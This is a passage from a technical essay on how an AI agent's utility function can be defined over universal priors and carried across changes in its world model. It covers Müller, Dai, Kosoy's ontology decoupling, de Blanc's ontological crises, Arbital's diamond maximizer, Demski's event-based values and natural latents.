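Müller proved that no such weights exist for the set of all universal machines. His proof uses an endless chain of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \dots$ in which $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If all the bits are 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into $M_{i+1}$. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at $M_1$ and halves with each later machine, so the probability of never leaving is $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac78 \times \cdots$, or about 0.29. With at least this probability, the process never returns to $M_1$, so the shares never settle. Müller compared the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly altered copies of itself.

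Some restricted families of machines do have natural weights. In one of his examples, a particular string turns every machine in the family back into the same universal machine. But the weights then depend on which string and machine somebody picked.

He also gave a more general reason for the failure. If we use a computable one-to-one rule to swap around the output strings of any family of machines that has natural weights, we in general get another family with equally good weights, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the original. Müller reads the swap as a renaming of the objects that the strings describe, and argues that the same ambiguity will prevent any other method from finding a canonical machine. He has not proved this for every possible method, but the argument bears directly on Kosoy's defence, because such a renaming is a change of encoding, and Kosoy held that the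 encoding is no more arbitrary than the machine. If Müller is right, nobody can single out a machine without first deciding what its output strings stand for.

Averaging over universal machines with different weights doesn't help. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that any such average (with positive weights that a program can approximate from below) is itself the Solomonoff measure of some universal machine. Conversely, the measure of any universal machine, including a badly biased one, can be written as such an average.

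One could also do without a canonical machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a theory that makes only those predictions that hold for every universal machine. This standard is too strict for decisions. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no policy can do better than another in one environment without doing worse in a different one. Whenever two policies differ in value, which one ranks higher depends on the choice of universal prior. An agent that preferred one policy to another only when it ranked higher under every universal prior would therefore never prefer any policy to another.

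### A fact about the world or a preference?

Wei Dai had given up on an objective measure by 2007. In posts that he later collected as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he pointed out that there are infinitely many universal machines and therefore infinitely many universal distributions. Singling one out would require showing that its machine is uniquely suitable, and nobody knows what that justification would look like. He tried weighting sets by the length of their descriptions in a formal set theory, but then had to choose a set theory. When Kosoy later suggested picturing level IV as universal machines running on random bits, Dai asked how anyone could know which universal machine those machines were.

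The question would have an answer if reality were literally the output of such a machine. In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, one participant argued for taking a view like this seriously. A short program can run all possible programs by giving each a little time in turn, so the collection of all computable universes is simpler than most of its members. The hypothesis that they all exist may therefore be simpler than the hypothesis that only ours does.

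The other participant, a doctoral student in algorithmic information theory, regarded the random machine as a convenient fiction. In the student's view, there is some reason to trust the universal distribution as a predictor, but this is no reason to believe in the machine behind it. The argument from simplicity also seemed circular to the student, because it already measures simplicity by program length. Someone who believes in the whole collection still has to specify which universe is ours, which uses up the bits that the short program saved. The student nevertheless put the probability of some such multiverse at about a third, and ended the exchange slightly more sympathetic to it. But even the full hypothesis would not help an agent choose its weights unless it also specified the machine.

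Dai had drawn a different conclusion in 2007. He imagined a prisoner whose mind runs on a computer. The jailer throws a ten-sided die, makes 90 extra copies of the prisoner if it shows 0, and asks whether it did. If the answer is right, the jailer supports the prisoner's family. Counting copies, the prisoner has a 91% chance of being in a world with a 0. But all the copies give the same answer, and if that answer is "no", the jailer supports the family in nine worlds out of ten, so the prisoner should say no. Dai concluded that the weight of the outcomes one cares about is what matters, and that such weights can express how much one cares, in which case they can be subjective.

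Scott Garrabrant defended a similar view on LessWrong in 2014. He believes in a multiverse at least as large as level IV but denies that any part of it exists more, or is more likely, than another. He cares more about simple worlds, and he uses this preference where others use a probability measure. He still prepares to observe simple things, because his actions matter more to him in the worlds where he will observe them.

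Kosoy adopted this view in reply to Dai's question about the machine. Only the product of utility and measure has meaning, because only the product affects decisions. If $\xi_U$ and $\xi_V$ are the measures of two machines, then

$$\sum_x \xi_U(x)\, u(x) = \sum_x \xi_V(x) \left[ u(x)\, \frac{\xi_U(x)}{\xi_V(x)} \right].$$

An agent with machine $U$ and utility function $u$ makes the same choices as an agent with machine $V$ and the utility function in brackets. The invariance theorem keeps the ratio within fixed limits, so the new utility function is bounded if the old one is. The new function may not be computable, however, so an agent that must calculate its utilities cannot always make this exchange. One can move a change of encoding into the utility function in the same way. The machine and the encoding are then part of the agent's values, and Kosoy accordingly called the choice of Solomonoff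 measure as arbitrary and agent-dependent as the choice of utility function.

A reader of Garrabrant's post objected that it makes little sense to care less about people because complicated physics underlies them. Dai replied that one could care equally about all infinite input tapes for a universal machine, splitting that concern evenly between tapes that begin with 0 and tapes that begin with 1, and so on for each later bit. Simple universes would then count for more only because more tapes produce them. Another reader noticed that this weighting again depends on the language in which the tapes are written.

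Garrabrant's view explains why neither evidence nor mathematics has picked out a machine, but it doesn't help choose one. On this view, the 7 bits that separate paying from refusing in Dai's case reflect how much the tails world matters, and whoever builds the agent has to decide that.

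## What changes when the agent adopts a theory of physics?

The agent described so far averages utility over every string of bits, without using a theory of physics. Engineers designing a bridge instead use observations to find a theory, then consider only what can happen if that theory is true. In her February 2015 post *The Role of Physics in UDT*, signed Squark, Kosoy asks when an updateless agent may take this shortcut. She wanted to apply the answer to universes with realistic physics, including quantum mechanics, general relativity and eternal inflation. Stored copies of the post have lost their formula images, so the formulas below are reconstructed from its wording.

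### Planning with a theory

An updateless agent does not revise its weights on the evidence, but theories of physics come from evidence. Kosoy gets around this by dividing the agent's input into the observations it has already made, $o$, and whatever comes later. The agent then decides only what to do in universes where it observes $o$, and ignores how it would behave after other observations. (A full updateless agent would settle its behaviour in all universes at once.) The value of a policy $\pi$ for the inputs that begin with $o$ is

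$$\mathrm{val}_o(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_L\big[\, \mathbb{E}_\xi[U] \;\big|\; \text{after observing } o, \text{ the agent follows } \pi \,\big].$$

As before, $\mathbb{E}_L$ averages over the agent's logical uncertainty. The inner average still covers every string, so the agent hasn't updated.

Suppose that $o$ leads the agent to a theory. Let $\mu$ be the theory's measure, which gives the probability of each history if the theory is true. The obvious shortcut is to put $\mu$ in place of the Solomonoff measure $\xi$:

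$$\mathrm{val}_o(\pi) \approx C + \mathbb{E}_L\big[\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[U] \;\big|\; \text{after observing } o, \text{ the agent follows } \pi \,\big].$$

The constant $C$ stands for all the universes in which the theory is false. (The second term should also carry a factor for the theory's prior weight, but this factor is the same for every policy and can't affect the ranking.)

The shortcut requires a complete theory. Conway's law determines how a grid changes but not how it starts, and many theories in physics are incomplete in the same way. To get a measure on whole histories, the agent has to add probabilities for the initial conditions, which Kosoy calls a cosmology. Her example of a complete theory is a cellular automaton in which each cell starts in an independently random state. The cosmology can matter as much as the laws. A policy of sending gliders a long way across the grid may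 work well if nearly all cells start dead, but it will work badly if half start alive, because gliders usually break up when they hit other live cells.

Treating $C$ as a constant is also an approximation. It ignores any connection between what the agent does after observing $o$ and what happens in universes where the theory is false. This is harmless in Dai's case of the predictor and the coin if the coin toss is an event within the theory, because $\mu$ then covers both heads and tails, and an agent that sees heads will still pay. But suppose the predictor pays only in a universe with different laws. The agent's willingness to pay would still earn it $10,000 there, but the approximation includes that universe in $C$, so the agent considers only the $100 loss and refuses. In such cases the approximation removes the behaviour that updateless decision theory was designed to produce.

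### A theory in the wrong encoding

Kosoy rejects the naive shortcut for a different reason, which applies even when $C$ is constant. The theory's measure gives probabilities to strings in whatever encoding suits the theory, while the utility function decodes every string with its own encoding $f$. The full integral over $\xi$ includes programs that print the history in $f$'s format, but the shortcut keeps only the strings in the theory's format.

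The glider maximizer can have a correct theory of physics and still decode it wrongly. Suppose its utility function uses the plain encoding, in which 1 means a live cell, but its theory is the Game of Life written in the inverted encoding, in which 0 means a live cell. An empty grid is then all 1s, which the utility function decodes as a grid full of live cells. Under the Game of Life's rules, these cells should all die of overcrowding, but they appear alive again in the next generation, so every one of them counts as faulty.

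If the agent builds a block, a two-by-two square of live cells that never changes, the utility function decodes its four cells as dead cells with five live neighbours each. Such cells should stay dead, and these do, so they count as lawful. Each block therefore removes four faults from every generation. More generally, every cell that is really alive after the first generation decodes as a lawful dead cell, while nearly every dead cell decodes as a faulty live one. Since the decoded grid also contains practically no gliders, an agent that used the naive shortcut would try to fill its universe with live cells of any kind.

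In this example, a person could simply rewrite the theory in the plain encoding. An agent that discovers its own physics has nobody to do this for it, and the right translation may be far from obvious. Kosoy's solution lets the agent try many translations at once.

### Ontology decoupling

The method uses a set $R$ of transcoders. Kosoy allows any programs that turn strings into strings, provided $R$ includes the identity, which leaves every string unchanged. Let $\ell(r)$ be the length of transcoder $r$ in bits, with the identity assigned length 0. The derivation has four steps.

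1. **Split the Solomonoff measure.** A random program begins with a given transcoder $r$ with probability $2^{-\ell(r)}$, and $r$ then translates the output of the rest. Let $\xi_0$ be the core, meaning the part of the measure that comes from programs that do not decompose in this way. The full measure is then approximately the core plus all its translations, each with the weight $2^{-\ell(r)}$.

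2. **Move the transcoder inside the utility function.** Averaging $U$ over translated strings is the same as averaging $U(r(x))$ over the original strings. This step is exact, and together with the first it gives
$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[U] \approx \sum_{r \in R} 2^{-\ell(r)}\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi_0}[U(r(x))].$$

3. **Take the sum out of the logical expectation.** The agent estimates each term separately, multiplies it by its weight and adds up the results.

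4. **Replace the core by the theory.** As in the naive shortcut, $\mu$ and a constant take the place of $\xi_0$:
$$\mathrm{val}_o(\pi) \approx C + \sum_{r \in R} 2^{-\ell(r)}\, \mathbb{E}_L\big[\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[U(r(x))] \;\big|\; \text{after observing } o, \text{ the agent follows } \pi \,\big].$$

The naive shortcut is the special case where $R$ contains only the identity. If $R$ contains more transcoders, some $r$ may turn the theory's strings into strings that $f$ decodes correctly, which is why Kosoy concludes that the ontology problem disappears.

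The split in step 1 is approximate because a program can begin with several transcoders in a row. If $R$ contains one 5-bit transcoder besides the identity, 1 in 32 random programs begins with it, and 1 in 1,024 begins with it twice. The sum misses the second group unless $R$ also contains the double translation. Errors of this size rarely matter, and a larger $R$ reduces them.

Step 3 would be trivial for ordinary probabilities, since the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Logical uncertainty is harder, because arithmetic takes time. Kosoy's example is doubling a mathematical constant such as the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), which behaves like a random quantity to an agent that hasn't computed it. If the agent's estimate of the constant is 0.55, its estimate of twice the constant should be 1.1, because doubling takes almost no computation. This consistency isn't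 guaranteed for operations that take much more computation. For example, one can know a 300-digit number exactly and still have no idea what its largest prime factor is.

Kosoy therefore requires the transcoders to need little enough computation that the agent can take out the whole sum, not just the factor $2^{-\ell(r)}$ in a single term. The limit depends on the agent's computing power. She treats the rule as something a good theory of logical uncertainty ought to satisfy, so the derivation depends on a theory she did not yet have.

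Like the naive shortcut, step 4 requires a complete theory and a constant $C$, but it also requires $R$ to be large. If $R$ is small, the core still contains programs that print the theory's histories in many other formats, so $\mu$ is a poor substitute for the core. The more formats the transcoders can produce, the more of these programs decompose into a transcoder and a simpler program. Ideally, the only programs for the theory that remain in the core are those that use the theory's own encoding.

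### One world, two policies

An invented example with a single world shows how the sum works. A theory describes this world correctly, but in an encoding that the utility function can't read. Policy p would score 0.6 and policy q 0.2 with the right encoding, but both score 0.1 with the wrong one because the history looks like noise. A 5-bit transcoder turns the theory's encoding into the right one.

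| | Weight | Policy p | Policy q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings as the theory writes them | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Strings after the 5-bit transcoder | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weighted total | | 0.11875 | 0.10625 |

The naive shortcut uses only the first row and finds a tie. Ontology decoupling adds $0.6/32 = 0.01875$ to p's score and $0.2/32 = 0.00625$ to q's, so p wins by 0.0125. (The weights add up to more than 1, but dividing them all by the same number would not change the ranking.)

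The length of the transcoder hardly matters in this example. With 20 bits instead of 5, p's lead would shrink to about 0.0000004, but p would still score higher. As long as only one reading depends on the policy, that reading's weight multiplies both policies' scores equally and doesn't affect which is higher. The agent then ranks policies as it would if someone had written the theory in the right encoding from the start.

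### When the wrong reading has a preference

The result changes if the noise isn't neutral. Suppose q scores 0.12 under the wrong reading and p still scores 0.1. The totals are now 0.11875 for p and 0.12625 for q, so q wins, although it is worth only a third as much as p under the right reading. With a 5-bit transcoder, q wins whenever its score under the wrong reading exceeds p's by more than 0.0125. This margin falls to about 0.0004 with a 10-bit transcoder and to about $3 \times 10^{-31}$ with a 100-bit transcoder.

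Kosoy addresses this with a condition in a footnote. She expects the term with the right transcoder to account for most of the total's dependence on the policy, though not necessarily most of its size. In the table above, the wrong reading supplies 84% of p's total, but it adds the same amount to q's, so the difference between them comes entirely from the right reading. Her example is the glider maximizer whose theory and utility function use different encodings of the Game of Life. She says the re-encoding term will dominate there but gives no proof.

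The inverted encoding is a counterexample for some values of $\alpha$, the penalty for each faulty cell. Let policy p build one glider and policy q build two blocks. Under the right reading, p scores 1 per generation and q scores 0, before discounting. Under the wrong reading, q's eight live cells avoid eight faults per generation. The glider avoids 5.5 on average, because it has five live cells and, in every other generation, a dead cell crowded enough to count as lawful. The wrong reading favours q by $2.5\alpha$ per generation. If the transcoder that swaps 0s and 1s takes 5 bits, the right reading favours p by only 1/32, so p wins only if $\alpha$ is below 1/80. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value used earlier for the glider count, the agent builds blocks.

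The full integral over the Solomonoff measure would probably avoid this mistake. The plain and inverted encodings need programs of about the same length, so both readings should have roughly equal weight, and p would come out ahead by $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ per generation. The error is in step 4, which treats the theory's encoding as the original and the other as a translation that needs 5 extra bits. The definition of the core doesn't justify this, since each encoding is a translation of the other. With ontology decoupling, the theory doesn't have to use the utility function's encoding, but its own encoding is still favored in a way that it isn't under the Solomonoff measure.

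Kosoy's condition is more plausible if the wrong encoding scrambles the history so thoroughly that it decodes to random static, with about half the cells faulty whatever the policy. But the exact number of faults varies by chance, and this variation can be large compared with the signal. For $\beta = 0.9$, the discounted numbers of faults in two independent pieces of static typically differ by about 22, which is worth 2.2 if $\alpha = 0.1$. One extra glider in every generation is worth 10 under the right reading, but a 5-bit transcoder reduces its weighted value to about 0.31.

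Two things can keep such accidents out of the decision. First, if the theory allows many initial conditions, the accidents mostly cancel. Over 10,000 equally likely and independent histories, they shrink by a factor of about 100, to 0.022, which is much smaller than p's advantage of 0.31. But the number of histories needed grows with the square of the factor by which the transcoder reduces the signal, so it soon becomes enormous for a long transcoder. Second, if the agent can't work out which policy leads to static that scores higher by chance, the logical expectation of the wrong reading must be the same for both policies. This protection would weaken as the agent gained computing power, and an agent able to decode the static in full might choose its actions based on accidents in the misreading.

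### Cheap transcoders and a large set

The requirements that the transcoders take little computation to use and that $R$ be large conflict. There are about two billion strings of up to 30 bits, and if most of them were usable transcoders, the agent would have to estimate a term for each. It could leave out the longest transcoders, which have the least weight. But the one it needs may be among them, and without it the sum contains only misreadings.

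The transcoders for realistic goals are likely to be long and slow. One example is the program from the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* that extracts a Game of Life from a laptop's memory. In the new formula, this program belongs to $R$, and the theory replaces the program that prints our universe. Even if the extraction program is as short as Kosoy argued, it has to find one laptop in a description of the whole universe, which may take immense computation. That could exclude it from the sum, which gives short programs a high weight but includes only programs that need little computation.

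The same goes for human values. The theory might describe quantum fields, and a transcoder would have to turn these into the people and emotions of Kosoy's innate human model. Ontology decoupling specifies how the agent should use and weight such a transcoder, but the agent also needs enough computing power to run it.

Another limit is that the agent may not have settled on one theory. If two theories favour different policies and need transcoders of different lengths, the lengths no longer cancel when the agent compares policies. The reweighting described earlier then applies, and a few bits can reverse a ranking.

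### What the later parts were to cover

Kosoy's post is labeled "Part I" and ends with a list of topics for later parts. The next part was to locate the agent in the physics. The formula requires knowing how the theory's histories would differ if the agent followed $\pi$, but a list of particle positions doesn't identify which particles make up the agent. A realistic theory also needs what Kosoy calls a phenomenological bridge, a link between its terms and the ordinary world that the agent experiences. She planned to supply this with a "Cartesian approximation", which would treat the agent and the rest of the universe as separate. Later parts were to apply the formalism to quantum mechanics (Tegmark's level III) and eternal inflation (level II).

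None of these parts seems to have appeared. The first part drew no comments on LessWrong, so its derivation did not get the kind of criticism that readers had given the previous post. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy returned to the problem of locating the agent, this time defining a hypothesis as a joint belief about physics and the results of computations.

Quantum mechanics is difficult for the 2015 method because a quantum theory doesn't directly assign probabilities to histories of definite facts. It describes a wave function, which may contain many branches with different outcomes. A transcoder would have to extract ordinary histories from the wave function, and the agent would need to know how much weight to give each branch.

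*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, an essay prompted by a question from Kosoy, studies a related problem in her later framework. Its toy agent consists of a policy and a memory tape. The agent and its surroundings form one quantum system that never collapses to a single outcome. The Born rule, the standard method for calculating probabilities in quantum mechanics, gives the probabilities for each possible measurement. The essay compares this model with the Copenhagen interpretation, in which every observation causes a collapse.

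In the toy model, copies of the agent with different memories can exist side by side, and the expected loss of a policy can differ from its Copenhagen value. But the essay proves a looser connection to the Born rule. The framework uses a set of admissible probabilities instead of a single one. The highest admissible probability that no copy of the agent observes an outcome is close to 0 if the Born rule makes that outcome nearly certain, and close to 1 if the Born rule makes it very unlikely. The essay describes the underlying framework as still tentative, and the model does not use Kosoy's sum over transcoders.

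The method needs a cosmology, and eternal inflation would have tested that requirement. In this theory, space produces new regions forever, so anything that can happen in a region happens infinitely often. To average utility over the regions, the agent would need a rule for how much each one counts. Physicists have proposed several such rules but have not agreed on one.

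## Can a goal be translated when the agent's model of the world changes?

Kosoy's utility function has to cover every universe before the agent learns anything about its own. An alternative is to define the goal in one model of the world and translate it when the agent adopts a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this change an ontological crisis. One of his examples is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its utility function can no longer be evaluated.

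### Two models and a map between them

De Blanc works with finite state models. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to one of $n$ hidden states, and this state produces a sensor reading. The model consists of a transition matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$ and a single matrix $A$. The columns of $T^x$ give the probabilities of the next state from each starting state, and $A$ gives the probabilities of each reading, which depend only on the current state. The available actions and readings belong to the agent's body and stay the same when the model changes.

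Let $O_0$ be the old model, on which the utility function $U$ is defined, and $O_1$ the new one. The method is to find a map $\phi$ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The translated utility function, $U \circ \phi$, gives each new state the average of $U$ over its distribution. If $\phi$ sends a new state to old states of utility 1 and 0 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the new state gets a utility of 0.7.

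De Blanc wants $\phi$ to depend on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical up to relabelling, $\phi$ should be the relabelling, and if they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should be nearly a relabelling. He therefore adds a map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse, and requires that each model can simulate the other. For example, translating the current state from the new model into the old one, applying an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as applying the action in the new model directly.

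He measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, which is zero if the probabilities $Q$ match the true probabilities $P$ and grows as they get worse. When the true outcome is certain and $Q$ gives it a probability of 1/4, the divergence is 2 bits. When $Q$ gives it no probability at all, the divergence is infinite. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The two maps should together minimise

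$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(The formula displayed in the paper has a misprint in the two sensor terms, so this version follows the paper's text.)

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensor detects whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the utilities of the four locations are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers the corridor has five locations.

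De Blanc searched for the maps by hill climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search found several local optima. In the best of ten runs, $\phi$ sends the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and the second and fourth locations to the old second and third. It splits the new middle location almost equally, with a probability of 0.503 for the old second location and 0.496 for the old third. In the other direction, $\phi^{-1}$ also matches the ends. It sends the old second location to the new second with probability 0.715 and to the new middle with probability 0.270, while the old third goes to the new fourth with probability 0.715 and to the middle with probability 0.283. (The small remainders go to the left end.)

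The translated utility of each new location is the probability that $\phi$ sends it to the old right end. This is 1 for the new right end and 0 everywhere else, so the agent still wants to stand at the right end. If its goal had been to stand at the old third location, the translated utilities would have been 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, from left to right.

The fit is imperfect. Suppose the agent is in the middle of the new corridor and moves right, which takes it to the fourth location. In the old model, $\phi$ places the agent in the second or third location, the move takes it to the third or fourth, and $\phi^{-1}$ translates the result back. This gives the new fourth location a probability of $0.503 \times 0.715$, or about 0.36, which is a divergence of 1.5 bits. No pair of deterministic maps could do better, because four old locations could reach at most four of the five new ones. Every new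 location is the result of some move, so the divergence would be infinite.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't tractable for large models. A model of 20 lamps that can each be on or off has about a million states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. He leaves open how to treat continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and agents whose sensors or motors change. He also questions the distinction between uncertainty about which model is correct and uncertainty about the state within a model. One could instead use a single large model, assign utilities to some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest. Kosoy later did something close to this with faulty cells.

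### A lamp in a sealed box

Even when a new model fits the old one perfectly, the translated goal can be wrong. Suppose an agent wants a lamp to be lit, and the lamp is in a sealed box with a switch on the outside. The agent's old model has two states, lit and dark. Pressing the switch changes the state, waiting leaves it unchanged, and the agent's sensor gives the same reading in both states. The agent then adopts a new model with two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, which behave exactly like the old ones but aren't labelled lit or dark.

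One map sends $s_1$ to lit and $s_2$ to dark, and another does the reverse. Both reproduce every transition and every reading exactly, so both score 0, the best possible score. But the agent wants $s_1$ under the first map and $s_2$ under the second. Both maps are isomorphisms, so they also satisfy de Blanc's requirements. Hill climbing would return whichever map was closer to its random starting point.

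The corridor avoids this problem because its sensor distinguishes the ends, and because swapping the ends would turn left moves into right moves. A sensor inside the box would likewise solve the problem for the lamp. Recording the lamp's starting state in both models would also work if one state was more likely than the other, but the formula has no term for starting states. Adding a sensor isn't a general solution, because a goal about the world, as opposed to the agent's perceptions, is most useful for things the agent can't see.

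Kosoy's method counts both readings of the box instead of choosing one, and weights each by the length of the program that produces it. Here the lengths are about equal, so pressing the switch gains under one reading roughly what it loses under the other, and the agent is almost indifferent to pressing it. This is safer than picking a goal at random, but the agent still loses its original goal. The glider maximizer keeps its goal because Conway's law fails when live and dead cells are swapped.

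The two methods also treat poor matches differently. De Blanc's formula always yields some best map, even between models that have almost nothing in common, and $U \circ \phi$ does not indicate how well that map fits. An agent unsure between two new models would therefore use the translated utilities in both without discounting them for a poor fit. Kosoy's sum gives poor matches less weight because they need longer programs. However, de Blanc's method can compare two tables without a universal machine or a choice of encoding, since relabelling the states does not affect the comparison.

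### What is a diamond made of?

De Blanc assumes that someone can lay out both models as tables. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, examines the problem without this assumption. Its example is a diamond maximizer, an agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks precise, because one can measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

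The designers may not know what carbon atoms are made of. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may be made of something else. Arbital calls this the problem of unknown substrate. Or the designers may know exactly what diamond is but be unable to find it in the agent's model, which is the problem of unknown representation. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict its sensor readings. A program that predicts a webcam image perfectly may contain a complete model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for reading the number of diamonds out of it.

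One could remove the second problem by allowing only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms, listed in a known format. Arbital describes how an agent restricted in this way would fail in our universe. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe it believes exists outside the simulation. It would not value diamonds in our world, because it only believes in universes where carbon atoms are fundamental.

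Intuitively, the agent should instead decide that carbon atoms were nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's criterion is a candidate for finite tables, but AIXI's hypotheses aren't tables. Even a successful rebinding requires value judgments. Carbon-14 has the same chemistry as ordinary carbon but two extra neutrons, and the old goal doesn't specify whether it counts. Kosoy's sum would settle this by program length. "Six protons" is a shorter test than "six protons and six neutrons", so carbon-14 would count for nearly as much as carbon-12. This may be acceptable for diamonds, but Arbital compares the case to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities of people and lack others, and few people would want program length to determine that.

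Arbital suggests restricting the agent to models in a transparent language, such as a network that shows which things cause which. A designer could then point to "whatever causes pictures of diamonds". The agent could also ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would need to find them in its model. If it defined them as made of carbon atoms, that definition would have the same problem.

A commenter on the article objected that the difficulty comes from the toy example. The commenter argued that no serious proposal would specify a goal by pointing at objects in a hard-coded model. An agent would learn what "programmer" refers to from its perceptions, and when its physics changed, its beliefs about what the word refers to would change too. The commenter granted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem. The objection works against the agent with classical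 atoms, but whatever mechanism learns what "diamond" refers to must still determine whether carbon-14 counts.

Soares (2015) argues in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that the difficulty arises before the agent's model changes. Legg and Hutter can score an agent by adding up its rewards, but to score a diamond maximizer, a judge has to work out how much diamond an environment's history contains. In their framework, that history is a Turing machine together with a record of actions and observations. Without a rule for finding diamond in it, nobody can state the problem the agent is supposed to solve, so Soares treats ontology identification as the last step in specifying that problem. He expects an accurate quantum model to contain something corresponding to atoms, but thinks the correspondence could be convoluted and full of edge cases.

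There may be no single solution. A University of Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that "ontology identification" covers several problems of different difficulty. Some come from a change in the level of detail, as when atoms turn out to have parts, and others from a change in the physical or social context.

### Values without a base level

Every approach so far places the agent's values on complete states or histories. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that this is the mistake. On the view he calls reductive utility, each possible world is a complete physical configuration, and utility is a computable function of these worlds. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the utility function must then contain a beauty detector that works on quarks.

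His alternative uses a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed. It gives probabilities and values to events, such as "the room is clean", that the agent can describe in its own terms. Tables and quarks have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience. There need not be any complete worlds, since it may always be possible to add detail to an event. The values have to be coherent. If $X$ and $Y$ can't both happen, then

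$$V(X \text{ or } Y) = \frac{P(X)\,V(X) + P(Y)\,V(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}.$$

If two disjoint events have probabilities 0.2 and 0.6 and values 10 and 2, respectively, their union has value $(2 + 1.2)/0.8 = 4$. The values of events are basic here, rather than averages over worlds as in the reductive view, and the agent only needs to keep them coherent as it learns.

Demski also uses this to defend the goal from the procrastination paradox, which Kosoy's condition of upper semicontinuity excludes. Here the utility is 10 if the agent ever presses the button and −10 if it never does. No program can compute this utility from the full history, but the agent can hold a probability that it will ever press the button and revise it daily. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 for pressing on day 1, 1/8 for day 2, 1/16 for day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. Its expected utility is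 0 at the start, −3.3 after one day without a press and −7.8 after three. Pressing gives a utility of 10, so the agent presses at once.

Kosoy reviewed the post and agreed that the ontology problem is real, but thought the framework offers at most a hint of a solution. A complete solution would have to specify the language of the events and how observations change their values, and then prove something useful about the result. Coherence alone doesn't determine the new values. Suppose an agent values "this stone is a diamond" at 10, then learns about isotopes and thinks there is a 90% chance that the stone is ordinary carbon and a 10% chance that it is carbon-14. It can coherently value the two possibilities at 10 and 10, or at 11 and 1, because both pairs have a probability-weighted average of 10. The old event keeps its value when the theory changes, which is an advantage over a utility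 function that becomes undefined. But the agent still needs beliefs about which quantum states count as diamond, so much of the translation now depends on its beliefs rather than its values.

Kosoy also doubted that the button example generalises. Suppose someone chooses a program at random, and the button gets pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after exactly $n$ steps. A computer can easily generate histories with these probabilities, but no program can compute the probability that the button ever gets pressed, because that is the probability that a random program halts. The agent can't compute the value of the event either. Kosoy argued that her later framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, solves the ontology problem and keeps a utility function, though with caveats of its own.

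Demski replied that he had combined three separate points for illustration: one can define beliefs on events, one can define values on events, and doing so makes uncomputable utility functions look less strange. The first two hold despite Kosoy's example. He prefers a version based on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to statements that no program can yet settle, so that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit them. But he admits that when waiting has a real benefit, an agent using this version might postpone pressing the button forever while believing at every moment that it would eventually press it.

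### Concepts that two models must share

A goal would survive a change of model if it referred only to things that every adequate model has to contain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is so. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains them by a latent variable, a quantity that figures in the model but that nobody observes directly. Alice's is $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda^B$. The theorem has two assumptions:

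- **Agreement on observables.** Both models give the same probabilities for $X_1$ and $X_2$ together.
- **Mediation.** In each model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the latent variable is known, so the latent variable explains everything that connects them.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be sure that $\Lambda^A$ is a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if $\Lambda^A$ also satisfies a condition called redundancy. Redundancy means that each of $X_1$ and $X_2$ determines $\Lambda^A$ on its own. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent.

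To prove this, first suppose $\Lambda^A$ can be read from either part. The two parts then share this information, and by mediation $\Lambda^B$ contains all the information they share, so $\Lambda^B$ determines $\Lambda^A$. For the converse, Bob may use $X_1$ as his latent variable, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. Alice's guarantee must hold in this case too, so $X_1$ must determine $\Lambda^A$. The same argument applies to $X_2$.

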